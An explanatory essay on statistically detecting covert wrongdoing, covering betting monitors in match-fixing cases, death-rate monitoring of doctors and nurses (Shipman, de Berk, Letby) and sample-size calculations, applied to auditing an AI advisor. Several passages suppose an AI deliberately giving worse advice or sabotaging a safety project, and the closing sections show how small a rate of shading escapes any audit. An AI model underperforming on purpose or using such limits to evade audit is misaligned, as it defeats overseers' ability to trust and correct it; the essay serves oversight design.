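Sportradar supplies sports data and monitors betting for leagues and governing bodies, using software to raise alerts. According to its report *Integrity in Action 2025* (2026), the system tracks odds at more than 600 bookmakers and betting by individual accounts at hundreds of operators. The account data matter because a careful fixer can avoid moving the main odds. In one football match, the odds on the result stayed stable, but several accounts that rarely bet on corner kicks placed similar, unusually large bets on them within a short time.

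Human analysts then review every alert and look for an innocent cause. Some bettors may have heard about an injury before the model's operators did. A coach may have rested his best players for a more important match, or bettors may have corrected a bookmaker's badly set opening odds. In the example of the late goal, the analyst would check whether a goalkeeper had just been sent off, or whether one team needed to score to stay in the competition.

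The analyst can test each explanation. If a striker's injury moved the odds, a forecast that leaves him out should come close to the new odds, and the odds on the match result should have moved too. But bettors who know only that there will be a late goal have no reason to bet on who will win.

Unusual betting suggests at most that someone had inside information, not that anyone deliberately underperformed. A physiotherapist who bets against a team after seeing its best player limp is misusing inside information, but the players may all be trying to win.

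Forrest and McHale also evaluated Sportradar's detection system in 2015. McHale's *The Use of Forensic Statistics to Identify Corruption in Sport* lists that evaluation as a commissioned report, so it was not entirely independent. Such a system's forecasts are much easier to test than its final verdicts. When the model gives a goal a probability of 36%, a goal should follow about 36% of the time, but few matches ever lead to a confession or a full investigation that could confirm a verdict.

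Some alerts lead to independent evidence. Vice's *How to Catch a Match Fixer* recounts how Sportradar's analysts noticed a match involving AFC Hornchurch, a part-time club in the sixth division of English football, which led to the exposure of a fixing ring that extended to Australia, Singapore and Hungary. One success does not show how many other alerts were correct, but it illustrates how investigators can use alerts to decide where to look.

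### What 1,116 suspicious matches can and cannot show

Sportradar identified 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025, across 12 sports and 94 countries. According to its *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026), it monitored more than a million events that year, which would make about 0.11% of them suspicious. The full report instead gives a rate of one match in 709, or 0.14%, which implies about 791,000 matches. The two totals presumably count different things.

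Neither percentage is the base rate of fixing. If b is the share of matches that are fixed, d is the probability that monitors flag a fixed match and f is the probability that they flag an honest one, the share they flag is

bd + (1 − b)f.

A flagged share of 0.14% could mean that 0.14% of matches are fixed and the monitors catch all of them with no false flags. It could also mean that 1.4% are fixed and the monitors catch a tenth of them, or that none are fixed and the monitors wrongly flag one match in 709. Court cases and confessions rule out the last possibility, but they do not provide values for the detection rate d or the false-flag rate f. When fixing is rare, even a small f can account for many of the flags.

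Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. Sportradar describes the fall from one suspicious match in 608 in 2024 to one in 709 in 2025 as an improvement. But the number of suspicious matches fell by only 1%, from 1,128 to 1,116. These figures suggest that the total number of matches in the calculation rose by about 15%, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. If the added matches came from competitions that fixers rarely target, the rate would have fallen even without a decline in fixing.

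Detection methods also changed. Sportradar identified 682 suspicious matches with the help of AI, up from 436, and attributes a jump in suspicious cricket matches partly to better detection. It calls its figures indicative because it does not monitor every competition in the same way.

The company also contributed to 125 sanctions in 2025. Dividing that number by 1,116 would not give a success rate, because a sanction may concern a match from an earlier year, and one match may lead to several sanctions.

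### How a court treated the evidence

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears appeals against decisions by sports' governing bodies, considered betting evidence in a series of cases about the Albanian football club Skënderbeu. UEFA, which governs European football, has used a Betting Fraud Detection System since 2009. The system covers all matches in UEFA's own competitions and in each member country's top two divisions and cup (Football Legal, *KS Skënderbeu Case*, 2020). From 2010 onwards, it flagged more than 50 of Skënderbeu's matches (Football Legal, *Disciplinary Sanction*, 2019).

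If false alarms are independent of each other, bad luck is not a plausible explanation for so many alerts. Assuming the club played about 300 matches in that time and monitors flagged one in 709 honest matches, it would have received fewer than one false alert on average. But a model with a consistent error in its predictions for Albanian football could repeatedly flag the same honest club, so the court had good reason to want other evidence.

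In 2016 UEFA excluded Skënderbeu from the following season's European competitions, and the club appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. UEFA had to prove its case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard stricter than the balance of probabilities (more likely true than false) but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The panel upheld the exclusion. It accepted the betting analysis as valuable evidence, but held that the analysis needed support from external facts pointing in the same direction.

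The statistics could show that the betting was abnormal and that ordinary explanations did not fit it, but not who had arranged the fixes. UEFA did not have to name anyone, because its rules made a club ineligible if it had been involved even indirectly.

The one-season exclusion was a preventive measure rather than a punishment. In 2018, ruling on the club's dispute with the Albanian football association, CAS held that definite disciplinary sanctions cannot rest on mere suspicion. UEFA separately banned Skënderbeu from its competitions for ten years and fined it €1 million, and CAS upheld those penalties in 2019. The Swiss Federal Tribunal rejected the club's application against that decision in March 2020 because the club could not prove that CAS had violated its procedural rights, so the tribunal's ruling did not endorse the statistics.

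Forrest and McHale report that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) has accepted monitoring results as primary evidence. The 2016 ruling is consistent with this, as long as "primary" does not mean sufficient on its own. A company could make the same distinction by suspending an AI advisor on weaker evidence than the company would need to conclude that the advisor had deliberately given worse advice.

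### The college basketball case of 2026

In January 2026, US federal prosecutors charged 26 people over an alleged scheme to fix college and Chinese professional basketball games. They alleged that more than 39 players on more than 17 college teams had fixed or tried to fix more than 29 games over two seasons (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania, *26 People Charged in Alleged Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*, 2026). The alleged bribes usually ranged from $10,000 to $30,000 a game. Because the evidence includes text messages and cash payments, the case can be used to check the statistical methods.

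It is unclear whether betting monitors made the discovery. In their press release, the prosecutors described a two-year FBI investigation but did not explain what prompted it. Purdum (2026) reports in *Many college players among dozens charged in point-shaving plot* that two of the alleged fixers also faced charges in a separate case about betting on professional games. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sport, had been investigating about 40 players from 20 schools over the previous year, including players from almost all the teams in the indictment. The first lead could have come from a betting alert, the other criminal case or an informant.

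Several defendants have since admitted their part. Jalen Smith, one of the organisers, pleaded guilty in March. In October he was sentenced to six years in prison and ordered to pay about $1.1 million, according to Rybaltowski's *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison* (2026), which also reports that several major cases are due in 2027. The bettor Shane Hennen pleaded guilty the day after Smith's sentencing, according to Field Level Media's *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes* (2026).

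A former New Orleans player received a much lighter sentence of one day in prison and two years of supervised release (Tupikova, *Dyquavion Short Sentenced in NCAA Point-Shaving Case*, 2026). Prosecutors had sought 18 to 24 months for a former Buffalo player, who has also been sentenced (Tupikova, *Isaiah Adams Sentenced in Buffalo NCAA Point-Shaving Case*, 2026). The allegations against defendants who have not pleaded guilty remain unproven.

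The fixers generally targeted underdogs, so the players had to lose by more than the spread. When one game was tied at half-time, Jalen Smith texted a player that it needed to be a "blowout", according to *Jalen Smith Pleads Guilty to Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania.

Wolfers's test checks for too many narrow wins by favourites, so it would miss these games. Every successful fix of this kind turns a narrow win for the favourite into a larger one, which makes favourites look slightly more honest. Such fixes appear to be common elsewhere too. Sportradar classed 35% of its suspicious basketball matches in 2025 as involving the spread. Of those, 64% were suspected plans for a team to lose by at least a set margin, and the other 36% were suspected point shaving.

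A test designed for underdogs would not have detected the scheme either. Roughly 360 teams in the top division play about 32 games each per season, or some 11,500 games over two seasons. The 29 games are about 0.25% of these, compared with Wolfers's estimate of 1% for shaving by favourites. The true share of fixed games may be higher, since prosecutors counted only the games they linked to one group.

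About half of the 29 underdogs would have failed to cover anyway, so the scheme changed the result against the spread in at most 14 or 15 games. That lowers the share of underdogs that cover by about 0.13 percentage points, while luck typically moves it by almost half a point over two seasons. If fixing continued at the same rate, the effect would take about 110 seasons of data to reach two standard errors.

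Looking at one team's results at a time would not have helped much. Prosecutors allege that four players at DePaul University agreed to underperform in three games in 2024. An honest team has about a one in eight chance of failing to cover the point spread in all of three given games, so about 45 of the 360 teams would fail to do so by chance.

Deliberate underperformance can also fail to show up in the final score. In DePaul's game against Georgetown, the bettors wagered at least $27,000 on the first-half spread, and Georgetown led 41–28 at half-time. One of the accused players scored no points in the first half and 16 in the second. The players had no reason to keep underperforming after half-time, and a good second half could bring the final margin back to normal.

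Some fixes failed. The group bet at least $195,000 that Fordham would not cover the spread against Duquesne. Two Fordham players allegedly tried to underperform, but Fordham won. One of them texted Smith afterwards, "I tried." An auditor who studied only results would have counted this game as evidence of honesty, but the betting records showed a large wager against Fordham.

Monitors sometimes miss such bets, though. Sportradar counted only three suspicious basketball matches in North and Central America in 2024, while Purdum describes at least five allegedly fixed college games from that year. Sportradar may not have watched college basketball closely. The fixers also used several sportsbooks and had other people bet for them, which would have made the pattern harder for any one bookmaker to notice.

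### Which AI advice could leave a market signal

Betting can reveal a fix only if the market is large enough to make fixing profitable, and the college games without a spread had no such market. But a very large market can hide a fix, because a $50,000 bet that would sharply move the odds on a minor match might barely move them on a famous final. Detection also requires that someone bets on the fix and that monitors have a model to predict what the odds would be without those bets.

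Of all AI advice, investment advice best meets these conditions. Suppose many investors follow the same AI model, and someone secretly alters it to recommend shares in a small company. That person could buy the shares first and sell them to the model's followers at a higher price. A regulator could look for accounts that repeatedly bought just before the model changed its recommendation. Share prices are harder to predict than goals in the last 15 minutes of a football match, so the trading records would probably be more useful than the price alone.

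The supplier example is less promising, even if the favoured supplier's shares trade on a stock exchange. If the supplier is worth $10 billion and an undeserved contract adds $5 million to its value, the share price should rise by 0.05%. Ordinary daily movements of about 1% would hide a rise that small, and anyone who knew about the contract would gain little by trading on it. Medical advice to one patient, a recommendation to hire one applicant and most advice about software have no market.

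In all these cases, a person corrupts the AI system for money. An AI might instead deliberately give worse advice for its own ends, such as making a safety project fail or a competing model look unreliable. Betting on that outcome would not help it, and it would have no reason to tell anyone who might bet. Even with a liquid market and a perfect price model, there would then be no suspicious trades to detect. An AI that wanted money and could use a trading account might leave such trades, but their absence would not be good evidence that an advisor was honest.

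A company could create its own market by letting staff bet on whether each contract will turn out well. The prices would provide an independent forecast to compare with the advisor's results, which would help estimate how well an honest advisor would perform. They would not reflect information that only the advisor had. The market would also let any employee who could tamper with the advisor profit by making a contract fail.

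## Monitoring death rates in medicine

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in northern England, murdered patients for more than two decades. In 2000 a jury convicted him of 15 murders, and a public inquiry later identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. His crimes were far worse than shading, but he hid them in the same way, among bad outcomes that honest doctors also have. Most of his victims were elderly, and few people are surprised when an 81-year-old with a chest illness dies at home.

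In hindsight, death statistics gave a good measure of the harm Shipman did. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how Richard Baker counted the death certificates that Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or in his practice, and compared the total with the number expected based on other local doctors. By 1998, the year of Shipman's arrest, the excess among patients aged 65 or over was 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry confirmed a year after Baker's report. It is harder to say when someone monitoring the deaths as they happened could reasonably have raised the alarm.

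### A test that runs after every outcome

When an auditor applies an ordinary significance test to a doctor's record every month, each test could produce a false alarm. If the checks continue for long enough, even a doctor who performs normally will fail one. Sequential tests account for this repeated checking. Statisticians developed them in the Second World War to monitor weapons production, and Spiegelhalter and three colleagues adapted one for medicine in 2003.

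The test needs an expected risk of death, p, for each patient, estimated from facts such as age and illness. This is the risk adjustment, and it stops the test from penalising a surgeon who takes the sickest patients. The test then compares two hypotheses: that the patient's odds of dying are what p implies, or that they are R times as high. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives the score for each patient, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

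log[R / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient dies,

log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient survives.

Adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the running total measures all the evidence so far. The table covers four patients of an imaginary surgeon in a test for doubled odds of death (R = 2).

| Expected risk | Outcome | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
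| 10% | survives | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 50% | dies | +0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1% | dies | +0.68 | 0.88 |
| 10% | survives | −0.10 | 0.78 |

The death of the patient with a 1% risk counts more than twice as much as the death of the patient with a 50% risk. A total of 0.78 means the four outcomes are about 2.2 times as probable if the surgeon doubles the odds of death as they are if the surgeon performs normally, which is very weak evidence.

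The alarm threshold depends on the error rates the monitors will accept. If α is the probability of flagging a normal doctor and β the probability of clearing one whose patients have R times the expected odds of death, the test flags a doctor when the total reaches about log[(1 − β)/α] and clears the doctor when it falls to log[β/(1 − α)]. With both error rates at 1%, the alarm threshold is 4.6. With both at one in a million, it is 13.8, so making false alarms 10,000 times rarer takes only three times as much evidence. These error rates hold however often the monitors check the total, provided the expected risks are right.

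When monitors have only yearly counts, the running total for a doubled death rate is approximately

0.693 × (observed deaths) − (expected deaths).

Suppose a doctor's patients are expected to suffer ten deaths a year but suffer 18. The test's running total rises by about 2.5 a year, so it passes 4.6 in the second year and 13.8 in the sixth. With 14 deaths a year, the total tends to fall slightly. A test designed to detect a doubling will therefore often clear a doctor whose patients die 40% more often than expected. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to catch small amounts of deliberate harm.

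Good behaviour in the past can also hide later harm. If monitoring had continued through ten normal years, the same doctor would have a total of about −31. If he then began killing eight patients a year, the total would take more than 12 years to climb back to zero. A variant called the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long normal record can't delay detection in this way. This would help against an advisor like the enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth until a lie is worth telling. But a CUSUM chart that runs indefinitely will eventually flag every normal doctor, so its designers have to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare over a set period.

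### When the alarm would have sounded

Spiegelhalter (2024), in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, says that a sequential test with a very low error rate could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985, after only around 40 deaths. By the inquiry's count, about three-quarters of his victims were still alive at the end of that year. But nobody was collecting doctors' death rates at the time.

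The date of the alarm also depends on the data source and on whom Shipman is compared with. In their 2003 paper, Spiegelhalter and his colleagues found that it would have come in 1985 with one combination and in 1997 with another.

They applied the same test to babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. The test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart operations came out and provided a benchmark. Bristol's results were so poor that the choice of comparison mattered less. The Independent's *Rise in baby deaths at hospital ‘not an outlier’, Letby inquiry hears* (2025) reports that Spiegelhalter described "clear water" between Bristol and the 11 other centres in the analysis.

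The public inquiry into Bristol found failings in its heart surgery. Its surgeons were trying to save their patients, but the unit had set off the same alarm as a doctor who was killing patients deliberately.

### The other doctors who set off the alarm

The Shipman Inquiry commissioned a pilot to test monitoring on ordinary doctors. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) drew CUSUM charts for 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities, using deaths between 1993 and 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, even after adjustment for patients' ages. The data contained little else about how ill the patients were, so the researchers had to treat much of this variation as normal.

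That allowance made killing harder to detect. In the early 1990s, about ten more of Shipman's patients died each year than expected. Plus' *Could maths have caught Shipman* translates this into a shift of 1.7 standard deviations on the pilot's scale. By 1998, with nearly 40 excess deaths, the shift was 6.6 standard deviations.

Aylin and colleagues set one threshold to have a 97% chance of detecting a shift of two standard deviations, with a 5% false alarm rate. Shipman and 32 other doctors crossed it. A stricter threshold, for a shift of four standard deviations, flagged Shipman and 11 others. If it flagged doctors at the same rate across the roughly 27,000 in England and Wales, about 300 would have needed investigation.

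*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) followed up the five of the 11 doctors who worked in West Sussex. Their patients' death rates, adjusted for age and sex, were 1.45 to 2.39 times the county's. Nursing homes probably explained the high rates. More than a third of the deaths among the five doctors' patients occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally, and the doctors with the largest share of such deaths had the highest patient death rates.

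Two experienced doctors also read the notes of 153 patients who had died. They found no evidence of poor care, but in 39 cases neither would have been confident enough to sign the death certificate. Those cases looked suspicious until the investigators realised that the notes were incomplete. The two doctors knew whom they were investigating, which may have influenced them. Billett and colleagues point out that blaming a high death rate on nursing homes is not entirely reassuring, since care in the homes may be poor.

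The investigation was slow and expensive, and it covered only one year for each doctor. Practices also merge and split so often that monitors may have only about three years of comparable data. Over that period, even the most sensitive charts have less than an even chance of detecting a doctor who murders fewer than about ten patients a year.

### How a tiny probability helped to convict a nurse

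Police arrested Lucia de Berk, a Dutch children's nurse, in 2001 after a child died suddenly in her care. She received a life sentence, and by 2004 the courts had convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders. At her original trial, a criminologist testified that the probability of so many deaths occurring on her shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report commissioned by a section of the Royal Statistical Society, explains what was wrong with this figure. The criminologist had calculated a p-value for each of three hospitals and multiplied the three together. Each p-value was the probability of at least as many deaths as occurred there if only chance was at work. But p-values are at most 1, so their product generally shrinks with every hospital added. A nurse who had worked at 20 hospitals, with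 an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 at each, would get a product of about one in a million.

Combining the three p-values correctly would have changed the probability from 1 in 342 million to roughly 1 in 1.6 million, which still looks damning. Most of the error came from the data and an unrealistic model. Once statisticians allowed for these problems, the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25.

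The data were biased because hospital officials who already suspected de Berk had searched for suspicious events on her shifts. Suppose a nurse works half the shifts and 40 patients die, 20 on her shifts and 20 on the others. Investigators who know when she worked classify 80% of the deaths on her shifts as suspicious, and 20% of the rest. She is then present at 16 of the 20 suspicious deaths. The probability of her being present at that many or more by chance is about 1 in 170, even though patients died no more often on her shifts than on the others.

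There were also innocent reasons for more deaths on de Berk's shifts. She was a highly rated nurse who had qualified for harder tasks. A conscientious nurse checks patients more often, so she is more likely to find a death during her own shift than to leave it for the next nurse to find. Around the time de Berk took on harder work, managers also started moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward.

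Even if the figure of 1 in 342 million had been correct, it would have been the probability of the deaths given that chance was the cause, whereas the court needed the probability of innocence given the deaths. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Green and colleagues give the example that a dog is very likely to have four legs, but this doesn't mean that an animal with four legs is very likely to be a dog.

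To judge how likely a nurse is to be innocent given a cluster of deaths, the court also has to consider how rare murderous nurses are. Suppose one nurse in two million is a serial killer, and a cluster of deaths is a million times as probable if the nurse is a killer as if she is innocent. On that evidence alone, the odds are still two to one that she is innocent. There are so many nurses in the world that some will have extraordinary clusters of deaths by chance.

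The same evidence can be very persuasive when combined with other evidence. Green and colleagues mention the altered wills and medical records in Shipman's case, which would be hard to explain if he were innocent. In de Berk's case the other evidence was weak. It included doubtful toxicology and a diary entry about "a very great secret", written on a day a patient died. A court acquitted her at a retrial in 2010.

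Ruling out chance does not prove wrongdoing, as an American judge recognised in 1988. Jane Bolding had been the main nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist put the probability of this happening by chance at about one in 100 trillion. But nobody had seen her inject a patient with the alleged poison, and the judge had excluded a confession that police obtained by coercion. He acquitted her because the statistics showed that she was present but did not connect her to a criminal act.

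### The Royal Statistical Society's recommendations

Green and colleagues want investigators to separate the question of whether a crime has occurred from the question of who committed it, which de Berk's hospital had merged. They recommend starting with a list of everything that could have caused the deaths. On one English ward for newborns, a rise in deaths led to suspicions of a crime until a statistician found the date when the rise began. A doctor recognised that date as the day the ward had changed its supplier of milk formula.

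Their main defence against bias is blinding, which means temporarily withholding information that could influence a judgement. The people who decide which deaths are suspicious should not know who was on duty. In the example of the 40 deaths, blinded reviewers would have classed the same share of deaths as suspicious on the nurse's shifts as on other shifts, and the false pattern would have disappeared.

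Investigators should also look for evidence against their theory and adjust their statistics if they have run several tests. If an open-minded search for a motive or an act of harm finds nothing, that counts in the suspect's favour. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical “murder” cases* adds that all parties should consult professional statisticians and use only suitably qualified expert witnesses.

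### The Lucy Letby case in late 2026

Lucy Letby was a nurse in the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. In 2023 a jury convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder others in 2015 and 2016. A second jury later convicted her of one more attempted murder. She is serving 15 whole-life orders.

At Letby's trial, prosecution experts testified that someone had deliberately harmed the babies, for example by injecting air or giving them insulin. The prosecution did not rely on a calculated probability like the one in de Berk's trial. It also presented Letby's handwritten notes as a confession, while the defence described them as expressions of distress. She failed to have her convictions overturned on appeal.

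Her critics and defenders disagree most about the medical evidence. Reuters' *Final Lucy Letby Baby Murders Report Due Amid Conviction Questions* (2026) reports that several specialists have publicly challenged it. They also dispute a chart the prosecution showed the jury, in which Letby was on duty for every suspicious event. The Justice Gap cites the doctor and journalist Phil Hammond, who says that the chart left out at least 35 other deaths and collapses, and that ten babies died when she was not on duty. The chart would have the same flaw as the data on de Berk if the prosecution chose the events partly because Letby was present, but her presence at all of them would be much stronger evidence if medical experts had identified them independently.

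The unit had between one and three deaths a year from 2010 to 2014, then eight in 2015 and five in the first half of 2016. Spiegelhalter told the public inquiry into the case that the 2015 figure justified a local investigation but was not an outlier. He would expect chance alone to produce one such rise each year among the UK's roughly 150 neonatal units.

That comparison covers only 2015. At the earlier average of 2.4 deaths a year, the probability of 13 or more in 18 months is about 1 in 10,000. But the 18-month period was chosen after the deaths were known, and the calculation treats the earlier average as exact, although Spiegelhalter found those years surprisingly consistent. The hospital's death rate in 2015 and 2016 was only 10% above the average for similar units. Even if the rise was not due to chance, the figures cannot show whether the cause was murder, poor care or sicker babies.

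The inquiry published its final report in September 2026. CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* (2026) quotes the report's finding of a "complete failure at all levels" to protect the babies. But the inquiry's chair had said that criticism of the convictions was outside her remit, so the report is not an independent finding of Letby's guilt.

Letby's convictions stand, and her remaining hope of overturning them is the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which examines possible miscarriages of justice and is considering her application. In August, the Metropolitan Police began investigating one aspect of the original case at the commission's direction. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence.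 In November, her lawyers requested an urgent review, citing reported safety concerns about the clinical work of Peter Hindmarsh, a prosecution expert, and alleged failures to disclose information (IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026)).

### What an alarm justifies

Edile Murdoch, a doctor who gave evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry into the Letby case, said that the pilot's charts would have drawn attention to Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. She added that the signal alone would not have shown that he was a murderer. It would have given investigators a reason to look at his records, which held the evidence of murder.

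NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) describes a system that monitors maternity units with CUSUM charts. A unit that triggers an alert must carry out a safety check within eight working days, whatever the cause. The announcement says a red alert represents 99% confidence that the rise is real, which readers could easily mistake for a 99% probability that something is wrong. That mistake would do limited harm because an alert leads to a check, not an accusation. *Annex 3*, NHS England's guide to the charts, also tells staff that a signal does not necessarily mean a unit is unsafe.

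A company could monitor an AI advisor with the same test, replacing each patient's risk of death with each contract's risk of failure. After an alarm, the company could restrict the advisor while reviewers checked whether the contracts had become harder or a source of data had changed. The reviewers should judge whether each recommendation was reasonable without knowing which contracts the favoured supplier had bid for. Even if they found many unreasonable recommendations, the company would need other evidence of intent.

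## How many decisions a test needs and how often it accuses wrongly

Before comparing an advisor's results with and without a stake, an auditor can work out roughly how many decisions the comparison will need. If the advisor's error rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of decisions in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance, since a decision that fails with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). The denominator is the square of the gap the auditor wants to detect, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

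The number 7.85 depends on how often the auditor will accept false accusations and missed detections. By luck alone, an honest advisor's two observed error rates differ by more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time, so a test with a 5% false positive rate flags any gap larger than that. The observed gap exceeds this threshold 80% of the time if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 standard errors in total. The square of the unrounded sum is 7.85. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* lists the equivalents for stricter tests, such as 11.7 for a 1% false positive rate and 13.0 for a 5% rate with 95% power.

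If an advisor's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% when it has a stake, the auditor needs about 680 decisions in each group to detect the drop. If it falls from 90% to 89%, the auditor needs about 14,750 in each, or 29,500 in total. Larger gaps require far fewer observations. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used the same formula to plan a comparison of licensed and informal drug sellers. Earlier research had found that 12.3% of samples from one kind of seller and 28.2% from the other were substandard, and 97 samples from each were enough to detect a gap of that size.

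An auditor who already knows that honest accuracy is 90% needs only the decisions with a stake, and about 7,250 of them would reveal a one-point fall. An auditor who looks only for worse results can also lower the critical value from 1.96 to 1.645, which reduces the number of decisions needed by about a fifth.

### What raises the number

Suppose the advisor's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% only when the favoured supplier bids, which happens on one contract in ten. An auditor who suspects this needs 680 such contracts, which can be found among about 6,800. Without that suspicion, the auditor would compare accuracy across all contracts, where it falls only from 90% to 89.5%, and would need nearly 58,000 contracts in each group. Even an auditor who suspects the right decisions may have too few to test if the advisor underperforms only on the most important ones. A company that makes 20 of those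 a year would take 34 years to collect 680.

The formula also assumes that each decision is independent of the others. If an auditor puts each contract to the advisor in ten different wordings, the ten answers will tend to be right or wrong together. A set of m answers whose correctness has a correlation of ρ is worth only

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten answers are worth 1.8, so 680 answers about 68 contracts are worth about 124.

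Treating different wordings of the same question as independent leads to false accusations as well as missed shading. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An auditor who made the same mistake would flag between 24% and 43% of honest advisors with a test meant to flag 5%. The usual remedy, which the paper adopts, is to treat all the wordings of one question as a single unit when calculating the standard error.

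Random mistakes in recording outcomes shrink the measured gap in accuracy. If reviewers misjudge one recommendation in ten, whether it was good or bad, an accuracy of 90% looks like 82% and an accuracy of 85% looks like 78%. The gap falls from five points to four, and the test needs about 1,570 decisions in each group instead of 680. Reviewers who are harsher on the favoured supplier's contracts can create a gap where none exists.

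Auditors can limit this problem by having people check some of the judgements. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which several AI judges score every case and people check a sample. The method uses earlier results to choose the sample, and uses the human checks to correct for the AI judges' errors.

If a company awards 1,000 contracts a year and the advisor has a stake in half of them, it would take nearly 30 years to award the 29,500 contracts needed to detect a one-point fall. If each contract takes another year to succeed or fail, the audit would take even longer, and the company will have replaced the AI model long before it ends.

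### What lowers it

An auditor can put the same question to an AI model twice, once with a stake and once without, and the model need not remember the first time. Both answers then face exactly the same difficulty, so difficulty no longer adds to the noise. If b is the share of questions the advisor gets right without the stake but wrong with it, and c is the share it gets wrong without the stake but right with it, the number of questions is

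n ≈ 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

Suppose accuracy again falls by five points, with 7% of answers getting worse and 2% getting better. The auditor needs about 275 questions, each asked twice, instead of 680 in each of two separate groups. For a one-point fall, with 3% getting worse and 2% getting better, the number is about 3,900 instead of 14,750. These savings fit a finding by Wang, also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. The saving is smaller if the model's answers vary a lot between attempts, because many answers then get worse and many get better.

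Better measures of outcome help too. In the example of the reviewers who misjudge one recommendation in ten, halving their error rate would cut the number of decisions from 1,570 to about 1,050. An auditor could also record how much money each recommendation cost, which distinguishes a trivial mistake from an expensive one. *Statistical primer* gives the formula for comparing two averages of this kind:

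n ≈ 7.85 × 2σ² / (μ₁ − μ₂)²,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages and σ is the standard deviation of individual results. If half of that standard deviation comes from events nobody could have foreseen, such as a strike at the supplier's factory, and the auditor can strip them out, the number of decisions falls to a quarter.

### The amount of shading an audit cannot rule out

Suppose the auditor has a perfect benchmark and knows that an honest advisor is right 90% of the time. The number of honest failures in n decisions has a standard error of √(n × 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3√n. The standard error is therefore 30 failures for 10,000 decisions and 300 for a million.

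| Decisions | One standard error | Extra failures that a test detects 80% of the time | As a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 84 | 0.84% |
| 1 million | 300 | 840 | 0.084% |
| 100 million | 3,000 | 8,400 | 0.0084% |

As the record grows, an advisor can spoil more decisions unnoticed, though they make up a smaller share of the total. If an advisor adds failures equal to one standard error of the failure count, a test with a 5% false positive rate has only about a 17% chance of flagging it. The advisor can therefore spoil 300 decisions in a million at the same risk as 30 in 10,000.

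This is reassuring if every spoiled contract costs the company about the same, because a larger audit then limits the average loss per contract to almost nothing. But if an advisor can do lasting damage by spoiling a single safety decision, auditing any number of ordinary decisions won't rule that out.

The same limit appears in research on covert communication, where a sender, Alice, tries to send a message to a receiver, Bob, without a warden detecting that she is transmitting. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, studied a radio channel with random background noise. They added the warden's probability of a false alarm to his probability of missing a real transmission, a sum that equals 1 if he guesses without listening. They proved that, if Alice and Bob share a secret in advance and Alice knows a minimum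 level for the warden's noise, she can send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel while keeping the sum as close to 1 as she likes. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either the warden eventually detects her or Bob cannot read the message reliably.

Alice does this by reducing her signal's power in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of symbols she sends. The evidence in each symbol is proportional to the square of the power, so it falls in proportion to 1/n, and the total over n symbols stays the same.

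The same argument applies to the advisor. If it adds failures at a rate of c/√n over n decisions, each decision gives the auditor evidence proportional to c²/n, so the total again stays the same however long the record. Suppose the benchmark is 90% and the advisor adds six failures in 10,000 decisions, or 60 in a million. The inequality that Bash and colleagues use then implies that the false positive and false negative rates of any test of the record add up to at least 0.9, provided the decisions are independent and equally difficult. A test with a 5% false positive rate would therefore have at most 15% power.

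An advisor has no message to deliver, so a closer parallel is steganography, the hiding of a message in something innocent such as a photograph. Bash and colleagues note that a sender can safely alter about √n of the n symbols in such material. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) illustrates this with material four times as large, which can hide only twice as much at the same risk of detection.

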